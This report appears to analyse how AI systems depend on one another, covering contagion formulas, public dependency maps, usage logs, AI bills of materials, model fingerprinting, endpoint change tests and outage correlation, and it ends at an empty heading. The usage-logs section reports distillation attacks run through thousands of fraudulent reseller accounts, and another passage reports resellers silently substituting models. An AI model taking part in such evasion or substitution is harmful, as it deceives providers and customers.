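The formula comes from input–output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s and 1940s. He built tables of what each American industry bought from the others in 1919, 1929 and 1939 (Horowitz and Planting, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts*, 2006). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) still publishes such tables. BEA's *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) explains them with a baker, who relies directly on a miller for flour and indirectly on the farmer who grows the wheat. One table lists direct purchases per dollar of output, which corresponds to W. Another adds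 indirect purchases, so economists can work out how much more wheat the country needs when people buy more bread.

Engineers adapted the method to failures. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, describes a model that he and Jiang developed in 2001. Its basic quantity is "inoperability", the share of planned output that a sector fails to produce. The equation is

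q = A\*q + c\*

Here c\* is the initial damage to each sector, A\* holds the strength of the links between sectors, and q is the final inoperability of each sector. Repeatedly replacing the q on the right with the whole right-hand side gives c\* + A\*c\* + A\*²c\* + …, which is the path sum applied to a particular accident. His team used the model to estimate what nearly 500 US sectors would lose if a high-altitude nuclear explosion damaged the power supply and other electronic equipment. Coal, railways and the makers of kitchenware and plastics were among the sectors that would lose the largest share of their output. Coal was also among the sectors with the largest dollar losses, but the others were sectors such as real estate and retail.

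The method has also spread to banking. Aldasoro and Angeloni derived six indicators of a bank's importance from the share of its funding that each other bank supplies. In their five-bank example, the six indicators produced five rankings. The big retail bank, with 8 of the 25 units of assets, never ranked first. A bank with 5 units ranked first on the indicator that measures the effect of a loss of funding, because other banks supplied 80 percent of its money.

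Battiston and colleagues introduced a related method, DebtRank, in 2012. If a bank fails, DebtRank calculates the damage to a lender as its loan to that bank divided by the lender's capital, capped at 1 (*DebtRank-transparency*, 2013). Some relatively small banks turned out to be among the most important, and *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) credits the DebtRank paper with the idea that a bank can be "too central to fail". For small losses, the method comes close to Leontief's calculation.

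### Where the formula breaks down

The path sum is useful as an illustration of indirect dependence, but real AI systems break its assumptions in several ways.

The formula can understate a loss when a system has back-ups. Suppose C can use either A or B and needs only one of them. When either fails alone, C loses nothing, so both entries in W are 0. The formula then predicts no loss if A and B fail together, although C would stop. A hospital faces this risk if its two scribes use the same language model. The formula can also overstate a loss when two paths damage the same function. If C's direct loss of 0.1 falls within the 0.4 it loses through B, the total is 0.4, but the formula gives 0.5.

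Haimes's model does not account for substitution, a limit he acknowledges, and he advises using the model only where substitution is unimportant or the analyst works out its effects directly. Aldasoro and Angeloni note that a car maker may have to cut production if its tyre supply stops, whereas a bank that loses a lender can in theory borrow the same money from any other bank. AI systems also differ in how easily they can replace a supplier. An application that makes live calls to a model can often switch models more easily than a search system with stored embeddings.

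The formula also assumes that half a failure causes half the loss. Horowitz and Planting call the matching assumption in economics "proportionality", meaning that if demand for a product rises by 50 percent, so does the need for every input. Software often has thresholds instead. A shop that allows half a second for a fraud score will work normally when the score takes 0.4 seconds, but may turn away every customer when it takes 0.6. Some infrastructure models handle this by giving a link different strengths for different ranges of upstream failure, as in *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025). To do the same for an AI system, an authority would have to know each customer's threshold.

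Loops cause a different problem, because a loss can travel around the loop more than once. Suppose three systems each feed the other two, and each loses 0.4 of its function when one of the others fails. A loss of 0.1 in one system causes a loss of 0.04 in each of the other two, or 0.08 together, and each further round is 0.8 times the size of the one before. The losses across all three systems add up to 0.5, five times the original loss. With 0.6 instead of 0.4, each round is 1.2 times the size of the one before, so the formula gives an infinite loss, which is impossible.

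The largest eigenvalue of W, the factor by which a shock grows or shrinks per round in the long run, determines which of these outcomes occurs. In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) showed that in their model of bank lending, losses die away if this eigenvalue is below 1. If it is above 1, at least one bank fails, however small the first shock. The original DebtRank method avoided endless loops by letting each bank pass on its losses only once. Bardoscia and colleagues let banks keep passing them on, but capped each bank's losses at its total capital. For 183 European banks, total losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as under the original method.

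Loops exist among AI models too, and whether they appear in the graph can depend on the unit. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on web text that Claude 3 had generated, and that the new model repeated the old one's false statements. This would be a single arrow from Claude 3 to Claude 4 in a graph of versions, but a loop from Claude to itself in a graph of model families.

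The weights of the links are mostly unknown. Even for banks, which report to supervisors, data on who lends how much to whom are seldom public. Bardoscia and colleagues had only each bank's total borrowing and lending, so they generated 100 networks consistent with those totals and averaged the results. Aldasoro and Angeloni mention that a popular way of filling such gaps spreads loans over too many pairs of banks, and that it underestimated contagion when compared with real Italian data. For AI companies, Cen and colleagues weight a link by the number of relationships they found in public documents, which doesn't measure how badly either company would suffer without the other.

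An authority that can only guess the weights can still calculate a range. If C's direct dependence on A is 0.1, A's effect on B is between 0.3 and 0.7, and B's effect on C is between 0.6 and 0.9, then C's total dependence on A is between 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 and 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. This range is too wide to rank two similar systems, but it shows that the direct figure is far too low as a measure of total dependence.

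A single number per arrow also combines the effects of outages and wrong answers. Hong and colleagues separate static dependence, where a developer uses a source once, from dynamic dependence, where one system relies on another in real time. For a student model and its teacher, the weight for an outage is 0, but the weight for an error may be high. An authority would therefore need separate tables of weights for outages and errors, and the error table would be harder to fill. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) summarises work by Hopkins and colleagues, who found that upstream design choices, such as constraints meant to make a model fairer, spread through AI supply chains in complex ways.

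Finally, dependence changes over time. A hospital's coding tool might lose 0.8 of its function if the scribe fails on a Monday morning and 0.05 if it fails at three o'clock on Sunday night. An average would understate the Monday loss, which is the one the hospital needs to plan for. Weights also go out of date. Haimes notes that the detailed US tables behind his model appear only every five years. That may be acceptable for coal and railways, but providers replace model versions much more often, and a new version can change how well every downstream system works without adding or removing any arrows.

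## Mapping dependence from public records

A provider's customer list is private, but public records show some dependence. Companies announce deals, developers state which model they started from, and open-source code shows which models it loads. Researchers have used such records to draw several large maps, but the arrows represent a different relationship in each one. This limits what an authority can learn from the maps about systems that feed other systems.

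### Datasets, models and products

Later mapping efforts build on Ecosystem Graphs, a project at Stanford University. In March 2023, the paper *Ecosystem Graphs* described a map of 262 "assets" (datasets, models and applications) from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. One asset depends on another if its makers needed the other to build it. One chain begins with LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web. Researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of it, and the company Stability AI adapted that model into Stable Diffusion Reimagine, which turns one picture into several variations.

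In *Ecosystem Graphs*, the post that launched the project, Bommasani, Liao and Liang asked which products would suffer if OpenAI's API went down. They named four "hubs", or points with unusually many connections. Two were datasets rather than AI systems. Organisations such as Meta and Microsoft used The Pile to train models, and P3 is for teaching models to follow instructions. The third was PaLM, Google's language model, whose dependents in the post were Google's own models for robotics, medicine and vision. The fourth was the ChatGPT API, which already had products in many industries built on it and was the only hub that clearly sent its outputs into other companies' products.

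*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) reported that by 2024 the map had grown to 568 assets from 117 organisations. Of these, 359 were models, 112 were datasets and only 97 were applications. The team checked new research papers daily and followed developers' blogs, social media and press coverage. The platform Hugging Face alone hosted more than 150,000 models, so the team included only assets that were prominent, had a large impact or represented a wider class. For each one, someone listed the assets it depended on, and a maintainer checked the entry against a public source.

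Bommasani and colleagues started from the downstream products because nobody knows everything built on something like ChatGPT, whereas a product's maker may say what it runs on. The map therefore shows a link to a hub only when somebody has noticed the dependent product and chosen to record it. The team uses the term "dark matter" for assets and links that must exist but that nobody has disclosed, such as the training data of GPT-4. Dark matter is especially common among applications, whose makers often advertise that they use "OpenAI" without naming the model. The team marked some of these gaps by entering "Unknown" if the information must exist somewhere and "None" if an annotator searched and found nothing.

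The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced a review of the market for these models in May 2023. It first proposed to build its own database, but used the Stanford team's after working with them for several months. Its September 2023 report used the map to see which developers had released the most models, and found that 42 percent of the models in it had open weights, meaning that anyone could download their parameters. The 2024 AI Index, an annual review of AI trends, used the same data to count models by developer, country and type of release. These examples all count models without tracing the dependencies between them, so they provide little evidence of whether the recorded dependencies are complete enough for an authority to act on.

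Bommasani and colleagues had a more ambitious use in mind, which they explained by comparison with cars. If a batch of brakes is faulty, the US road safety agency can trace the defect to the shared part, and manufacturers have to recall the cars that contain it. If LAION-5B turned out to contain poisoned data, no comparable body would tell the people who had built on Stable Diffusion.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the map. In 2024 the team said they updated it weekly, but that more than 50 assets had appeared in one week that May and they would not be able to keep up alone. Code Maven's *stanford-crfm*, a listing of the Stanford centre's software, shows a change to the map's files on 10 October 2024. The listing seems to date from about a week later, so it does not cover the two years since. An authority that wants to use the map should check how recent its entries are.

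### Companies and their deals

Bommasani and Liang also worked on the November 2026 map of organisations from which Cen and colleagues calculated their rankings of Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA. That map is much larger, and software does nearly all the work of building it.

The process starts from 36 model providers, ranging from OpenAI and Google to small firms such as Reka and LightOn. For each provider and each month since November 2022, a program runs eight Google searches that combine the provider's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". Two searches cover the whole web, and six cover three business and technology news sites. The program saves the text of each page it can open. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the page twice and lists the pairs of organisations that have some relationship. It labels the status, direction and type of each relationship. Types include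 investment, ownership, regulation and "provision" (one organisation supplies something to the other). The map therefore depends on an OpenAI model, and it could change without any change in the market if that model began to label pages differently.

By the end of October 2026 the program had collected more than 13,000 documents that mention about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, Cen and colleagues used only the 4,520 organisations that appeared at least three times. These had 37,472 links, counting repeated reports of the same relationship in the same month once.

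In a check of 50 relationships drawn at random, the article title, both names, the type and the status all matched the original pages in 45 cases. Four could not be verified, for reasons such as a missing page. In the remaining case, the model had labelled a completed investment as a proposal. One error in 46 is a good result, although with a sample this small the true error rate could be as high as about 11 percent. The check did not cover the direction of the arrows, and it could not reveal relationships the model had missed, because the sample came only from those the model had found.

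The direction of the links can be inconsistent. For a "provision" link, the arrow runs from the supplier to the customer. But the model can also label a company's use of another's product a "one-sided dependency", and then the arrow runs from the user to the supplier. Two articles about the same contract can therefore produce opposite arrows, and Cen and colleagues describe no step that corrects this. Most partnerships count in both directions. Cen and colleagues found that NVIDIA had the most organisations within two steps downstream, but that ranking combined all these types of link. When they used provision links alone, Google had 1,019, Amazon 1,018 and NVIDIA 1,017, practically a tie.

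OpenAI had 852 on the same measure, fewer than the much smaller French developer Mistral AI with 896. This is probably because a single link to a very large company brings in all of that company's customers. If Mistral supplies a model to Microsoft, every organisation that buys anything from Microsoft becomes Mistral's descendant, including those that never use the model, so a path between organisations does not always match a path between their systems.

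The map shows a few companies with most of the links. Cen and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same share and 1 when one company has everything. For established links between companies it was 0.835, and the best-connected tenth of companies had 80 percent of the links. They also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is:

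HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share of the links. If n companies had equal shares, the index would be 1/n, so 1/HHI is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. For links about AI models, this number was 27.6, although 1,204 companies had such links. For links about computing hardware, it was 18.4, with 740 companies.

The method probably accounts for part of this concentration. Every search contains the name of one of the 36 providers, so those providers appear in far more pages than the companies around them. Cen and colleagues take 27.6 being below 36 as a sign of fairly good coverage, but a search for 36 names could produce a similar figure in a less concentrated market too. The shares also measure how often the press and the companies report a relationship. Microsoft and OpenAI had reported links in all 48 months, each counted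 separately, while a supplier whose contract made the news once is counted once.

The paper also concludes that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have both risen overall since late 2022, after a dip in the first year. But 1/HHI has also risen, which by the paper's explanation means that the links are spread more evenly. All three can rise together if many small companies join the edge of the network, so these increases don't show that customers now rely on fewer suppliers.

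To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts organisations into communities of close neighbours. One community contains OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and another contains DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. They counted how many neighbours each organisation had outside its own community. Google had 574, the most, and OpenAI had 496. For links about models alone, OpenAI led with 213, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. In computing hardware, NVIDIA led with 165, against 48 for AMD. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of such companies. But these counts include investors, and they do not show the direction of the links or whether any neighbour could switch to another supplier. A firm whose only customers were three hospitals that could not replace it would score zero if the hospitals belonged to its own community.

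The paper lists several limitations. The sources are almost all in English, Google's ranking affects which pages the program finds, and paywalls block some of them. Public documents omit private deals and overrepresent famous companies, and about 80 percent of the monthly links rest on a single document. Even when many documents cover a deal, their accounts can conflict. In February 2026, 31 documents described NVIDIA's investment in OpenAI, but one reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and another a deal of roughly $20 billion.

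Cen and colleagues consider the choice of the 36 starting names the method's most important limitation. A company that sells fraud scores to insurers, for example, enters the map only if it appears on a page found by searching for one of those names. They hope to add more names, which takes only a small change to a settings file, but someone has to know each name first. The method is therefore much better at finding what is connected to known providers than at discovering unknown ones.

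### Descent between models

For open-weight models, developers' own descriptions allow a much finer map. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. A model's record can include a tag that names its "parent", the model it was made from. The child may be a fine-tuned version, which has had further training; an adapter, which is a small set of added parameters; a quantised version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory; or a merger of several models. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to reconstruct family trees.

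One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions have children of their own, and one has many more descendants than the other. The developer of a model in the last generation may never have dealt with IBM.

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children of any model on the platform. The most downloaded model was a classifier from a publisher called Falconsai that detects explicit images. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people may use it to moderate content. If so, it could determine which pictures appear on many websites. Falconsai is not one of the 36 providers at the start of the supply-chain map, and its model would hardly count as a hub by its number of descendants. But download counts can also mislead, because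 a company can download a model a thousand times for testing, or once and then run it for millions of customers. The EU study that proposes counting a model's users rejected public proxies for that number.

Downloads show that people use models derived from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models received 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and models at least two derivations removed from the original received 7 percent.

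Information gets lost as developers derive new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues compared the model cards, or documentation pages, of parent models and the children derived from them. On average the parent's card was about twice as long, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires developers to pass on its terms, but when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard licences without that condition. A company that picks a third- or fourth-generation model may therefore get the shortest description and the least reliable statement of how it may use the model.

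The trees also depend on developers naming the parent model. About a third of the models had no model card, and missing cards were far more common among models outside any family. Some of these are probably descendants whose developers never named the parent.

Being descended from a model is also different from being fed by its outputs. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its parent's parameters but, like a distilled student, does not need the parent afterwards. It can still inherit the parent's faults, and the trees help to find these cases. They also show which models share a base, which is when hidden traits pass most easily from a teacher's answers to a student. However, they do not show which model was the teacher. If a developer fine-tunes Gemma on answers from a Qwen model, the tree links the new model to Gemma but not to Qwen, even though it was trained on Qwen's outputs and not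 Gemma's. Developers can name the training dataset in a separate tag, but the most common entry there was "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of pictures that does not identify the dataset.

### Models inside software

A model's family tree shows only published models, so researchers have to look at programs themselves to see which ones use a model. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Software Dependencies 2.0* for open-source projects on GitHub, where developers share code. They started with 28,575 projects that use pre-trained models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, a similar collection. They sampled 650 popular projects and studied the 401 in which a model does part of the program's main work.

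Conventional software components are fairly easy to trace because developers list them, often with version numbers, in a standard file that other tools can read. Models seldom appear in such a list. Yasmin and colleagues found that projects name their models in code, settings files and documentation without any consistent pattern, and that only 21.2 percent documented them outside the code. Their example loads a language model by name, without specifying a version. If the model's publisher replaced the files under that name, the next installation would fetch the new ones, and the model could change without anyone noticing. The US government promotes inventories of software components, known as software bills of materials, but an inventory compiled only from the standard files would miss most of these models.

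Of the projects, 52.6 percent used more than one pre-trained model. Yasmin and colleagues classed 37 percent of the models in these projects as interchangeable, meaning one could replace another, and 23 percent as complementary, meaning they did different jobs. This is the only mapping effort that records anything about substitutability. The classification describes what the code allows, so a developer would still have to test whether swapping models worsens the results.

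In half of the projects, models interacted with other models. In one pattern, "feature handoff", a model turns raw material such as an image into a list of numbers and passes the list to a second model. In others, one model evaluates or refines another's output. These interactions are the clearest public evidence that the outputs of one AI system enter another. But they usually take place inside one program, between copies that the same developer has installed. The developer can see both models and is in a good position to find a fault. Cases in which the two systems belong to different organisations are harder, and a study of individual projects cannot find them. The dataset also leaves out projects that only call a commercial model through an API, which is how much business software uses AI.

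### Whether the arrows show outputs entering another system

The table compares the arrows in the four main maps by what they reveal about outputs.

| Map | Points | Meaning of an arrow | Evidence that outputs enter another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem Graphs | Datasets, model families, applications | Somebody needed one asset to build the other | Fairly good for an application that names its model, but an arrow from a training dataset looks the same |
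| Cen and colleagues | Organisations | Supply, investment, partnership and other ties | Weak, and only for supply links that involve models |
| Laufer and colleagues | Single open-weight models | A developer adapted one model from the other | None, because the child copies parameters |
| Yasmin and colleagues | Software projects and the models they load | The code loads the model | Direct, but only within one project |

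The hospital billing chain shows the limits of these maps. Its first link runs from a language model to a scribe. Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance announced that its 2023 scribe used GPT-4, so someone could have added that link to Ecosystem Graphs. The supply-chain map would probably record it as a single link from OpenAI to Microsoft that also covers every other Microsoft product using an OpenAI model. The Hugging Face trees would omit it because GPT-4 is not an open-weight model, and the GitHub study would omit it because the scribe's code is private.

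The second link runs from the scribe to the coding tool, and none of the maps would be likely to show it. The two products may come from companies that have no contract with each other, and they exchange text through the hospital's record system without any press release. At best, the supply-chain map would have an arrow from each company to the hospital, which would show that the hospital had bought both tools but not that one reads what the other writes. The third link, from the hospital's codes to the insurer's fraud detector, exists because insurers screen the claims they receive, so it would not appear as a deal about AI either.

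Many arrows on the maps also show links other than the flow of AI outputs, such as NVIDIA's chip sales to AI companies and funds' investments in them. These links matter for other questions, such as whether a chip shortage would slow the whole industry. But an authority that ranked organisations by all their arrows would mix the makers of AI systems with the firms that finance and equip them. No map shows how badly a system would be affected if its supplier failed. A list of everything downstream of OpenAI's API would include both products that would stop within seconds of an outage and models that needed the API only while their developers were collecting training data. It would leave out products whose makers don't disclose which model they use.

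An analyst could learn more by joining some of the maps. Many programs on GitHub load Hugging Face models by their unique names, so the analyst could trace a program to its model, and the model through its family tree to the original. This would show, for example, whether a program's main model and its backup descend from the same base and so may share a flaw. Adding the other maps would lose this detail, because Ecosystem Graphs treats all sizes of a model as one point and the supply-chain map treats all of Google as one point. The joined map would be most precise for open-weight models in open-source programs, whose code anyone can already read, and least precise for commercial systems such as the scribe and the fraud detector, where the evidence is in contracts, API logs and the settings of private software.

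## Finding dependence that public records miss

Commercial links missing from public documents can still show up elsewhere. A model's provider logs the requests it receives. Security guidance and data-protection law lead companies to list the components and suppliers behind their products. Outsiders can ask a product test questions and compare its answers with those of known models. When a supplier goes down, the services that rely on it may stop at the same time.

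### Usage logs

For each API request, the provider can record the account, the model version, the time, and the length of the question and the answer. It also knows who pays the bill, and it may keep the text.

Request records contain a lot of information even without the text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from more than 60 providers. For each request, the records included the model, the company that ran it, the response time, and whether the model could call outside tools, but none of the text. To learn what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25 percent of requests, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

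The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives similar figures for Claude. It sorted anonymised API transcripts by task and found that 15 groups of tasks, mostly coding, made up about half the traffic. Processing business and recruitment data made up 1.9 percent. Anthropic classed 77 percent of business API use as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on its chatbot. Automated tasks are more likely to feed another program, but these figures don't show how many programs there are. The 1.9 percent could come from one platform that screens applicants for thousands of employers, or from thousands of firms that each screen their own.

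Counting accounts doesn't solve this, because the number of accounts can be far above or far below the number of dependent organisations. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned requests to countries by billing address, and warn that one enterprise account may combine activity from several regions. A gateway such as OpenRouter or Vercel's can also appear to a model's provider as one customer. Conversely, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that supply Claude to companies in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests of different customers.

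A provider can sometimes work out who is behind an account. Anthropic traced about 24,000 accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and matched some request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It concluded that the companies were training their own models on Claude's answers, a form of dependence that normally leaves little trace. But Anthropic was investigating what it considered theft, and a provider has much less reason to investigate ordinary customers this closely.

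Labeling requests by application would take less work. A program that uses OpenRouter can send its application's web address with each request, and OpenRouter's *App attribution* explains that only applications that do this appear in its public rankings. If gateways had to pass such labels on to the model's provider, the provider could count applications instead of accounts.

Usage logs end with the provider's answer, so they don't show the coding tool that reads the scribe's notes. They also miss open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. The OpenRouter study excludes these models and companies' internal systems.

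### Bills of materials and subprocessor lists

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list that adds models and datasets to the components in an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). The maker of a product usually generates the list with a tool that scans its code and model files, and gives it to customers. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names two widely adopted formats: SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. According to *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), CycloneDX 1.6 can record a model's name, identifier, version and licence, and a hash of each of its files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two products whose model files have the same hashes run the same model.

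The latest government guidance specifically for AI is a voluntary list of minimum entries that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May 2026. The entries fall into seven groups, covering the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should include its producer, its version and its lineage, meaning the models its developers fine-tuned or distilled it from. An accurate entry for a distilled model would therefore name its teacher model, which the family trees on Hugging Face omit. These entries add to the general ones for software, for which the current guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued with agencies from other countries.

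None of the G7 entries records who uses a system's outputs. The closest is "system data flow", which describes how data moves between a system's components and can list the outside APIs it calls. The scribe's list could name the language model's API, but it has no place for the coding tool, which is not part of the scribe. An authority that collected the lists for all products could count how many name a given model. This would still miss AI outputs that arrive as ordinary data. For example, the fraud detector's list would show that it takes in insurance claims, but not that another AI system chose the codes in them.

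Customers of a commercial API also can't compute the model's hash, because they never receive the files. Under the G7 guidance, they should enter the hash as unknown. They have to copy the name and version from the provider, so if the provider changes the model under the same name, the list becomes wrong.

Few companies produce such lists yet. Pepe and D'Amici (2026) found in *AIGen* that tools for generating standard AI lists automatically were still scarce, and built one that uses language models to help fill in the lists. The law may lead more companies to produce them. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. That requirement covers software in general and doesn't by itself produce a full list of models.

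Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before it passes the data to another company, known as a subprocessor. If that authorisation is general, the company must tell the client in advance about any change of subprocessor. Many software firms do this on a public web page that lists each subprocessor's name, purpose and location. A scribe company in Europe that sent patients' conversations to a rented model would normally have to list the model's provider. An authority could compare the pages of several hundred firms to see which AI providers recur, and save copies over time to see when a firm switches provider.

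However, the entries are coarse. An entry for "Microsoft" might refer to email, storage or a language model, and entries rarely include the model's version. A supplier that handles no personal data does not have to be listed. The insurer would not appear on the hospital's or the scribe company's list either, because it processes claims for its own purposes and not on their behalf.

### Identifying the model behind a product

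An outsider can check a declaration, or guess at a missing one, by testing the product, which researchers call fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) introduces a method that starts with a question suited to the product, such as a medical question for a medical assistant. A program sends the question to the product and to a pool of known models, and compares the answers. It then gives each known model the first part of the product's answer to continue, and compares the continuation with what the product wrote. Finally, it sends the product and the known models the same follow-up question, with the earlier question and answer as context.

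The idea behind the last two steps is that a model finds its own writing more predictable than another model's. A long passage of the product's own answer also reduces the effect of the hidden instructions that its maker has given the model. Half of the similarity score comes from the meaning of the two answers, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other half comes from their wording:

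word overlap = (word sequences found in both answers) / (word sequences found in either answer)

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 models, each behind 18 sets of hidden instructions, with 27 candidates to choose from. With three starting questions per product, it named the right model in 80.6 percent of cases and ranked the right model in its top five in 92.1 percent. Random guessing would name the right model less than 4 percent of the time. An older tool, LLMmap, scored 36.6 percent in the same test. Identifying each product cost about 4 cents.

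Much of this gap comes from what is often called the wrapper, which is everything a product's maker puts around a model, such as instructions and filters. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions, many of them about safety. A filter that rejects off-topic questions blocked 133 of LLMmap's 144 questions, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54, which were written to fit each product's subject. Neither tool is built for a product that sends different questions to different models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result less reliable.

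Fine-tuning also lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each at six randomness settings, and the method traced them to the original model in 8 of 12 cases. The test was small, and both versions had been trained only with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. If a model's source is outside the pool of candidates, the method may return the nearest candidate instead. It can return no answer when the top two scores are close, but a stricter rule also throws out more correct answers. The pool of 27 contained none of the strongest models on the market.

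Developers can also be wrong about which model they use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which an API serves a particular model, from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check that relied on LLMmap. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. A failed fingerprint check is evidence of a substituted model but not proof. The lower exam scores also suggest substitution, although a fault in the resellers' service could have caused them. A developer who honestly listed Gemini as a component might therefore have listed the wrong model.

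Reported accuracy can also fall sharply on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method that judges whether two services use the same family of models by comparing how many tokens each counts in the same text. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it. On held-back test data, it could judge only half the pairs, and it recognised half of the true matches among those.

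All these tests work only on products that outsiders can query and that answer in text. The hospital's coding tool returns a few standard codes, which leave little to compare, and the insurer doesn't let outsiders query its fraud detector.

### Detecting a change at an endpoint

A simpler question is whether an endpoint still serves the same model as last week. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. They vary slightly from one request to the next even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages from two periods:

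S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. To judge whether S is unusually large, they repeatedly shuffle all the responses, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate S. If random splits almost never give an S this large, the model has probably changed.

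In the laboratory, researchers compared five open models with 290 slightly altered copies. They measured accuracy as the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.915, and a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year with the test and $332 with the algebra questions. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting LoRA training because it alters the model so little.

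Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The researchers had no independent record of real changes, so they reported only very large jumps and may have missed smaller ones. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

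Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned the necessary numbers, and products built on those endpoints usually don't pass the numbers on. For services that don't provide them, *You've Changed* (2025) proposes a statistical test on the generated text itself. The paper also suggests that developers share the cost by collecting such text in public "observatories".

These tests can also reveal a shared supplier. In two cases, Chauvin and colleagues saw a free and a paid endpoint for the same Mistral model change together. If two differently branded products repeatedly changed at the same hour, an authority would have good reason to ask whether they use the same model.

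### Services that fail together

Outages can reveal dependence in the same way, without test questions. An analyst records when each product is down and checks whether its outages overlap with those of possible suppliers more than they would by chance. Suppose a product and a model provider are each down for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their outages were unrelated, they would overlap for about 8,760 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9 hours. An overlap of 40 hours would be strong evidence of a link, though not necessarily a direct one.

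Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used outages to study a market in which nobody declares suppliers. He built an archive of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services from January 2025 to October 2026. He then compared outages of AI coding services with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which records when a trader installs a new program and every trade that existing programs make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to an estimated 67 percent of its usual level (95 percent confidence interval, 49 to 92 percent). It had recovered by the third day. Trading programs already in use kept working, and one common type of trade ran at 99 percent of its usual rate during outages.

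These traders therefore seem to depend on AI to write their software but not to run it. An authority that looked only at whether the programs kept trading would have found no dependence. However, the result is an average for about 9,000 blockchain addresses. The blockchain doesn't show which AI provider a trader uses or whether the trader switched providers during the outage.

Two services that fail together may share a supplier other than an AI company. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports that a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. A product that failed then might have depended on OpenAI, Cloudflare, or both. To check for this, Wu accounted for outages at cloud providers, and the drop in new programs remained. Providers' own reports help little, since 95 percent of those in his archive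 give no cause. Among outages affecting developers that had a stated cause, 27 percent were attributed to an upstream cloud service.

Outages don't reveal the suppliers of a product with a good backup, or the teacher of a distilled model. They don't reveal silent changes either, so the analyst has to use the endpoint tests to look for those.

### Combining the evidence

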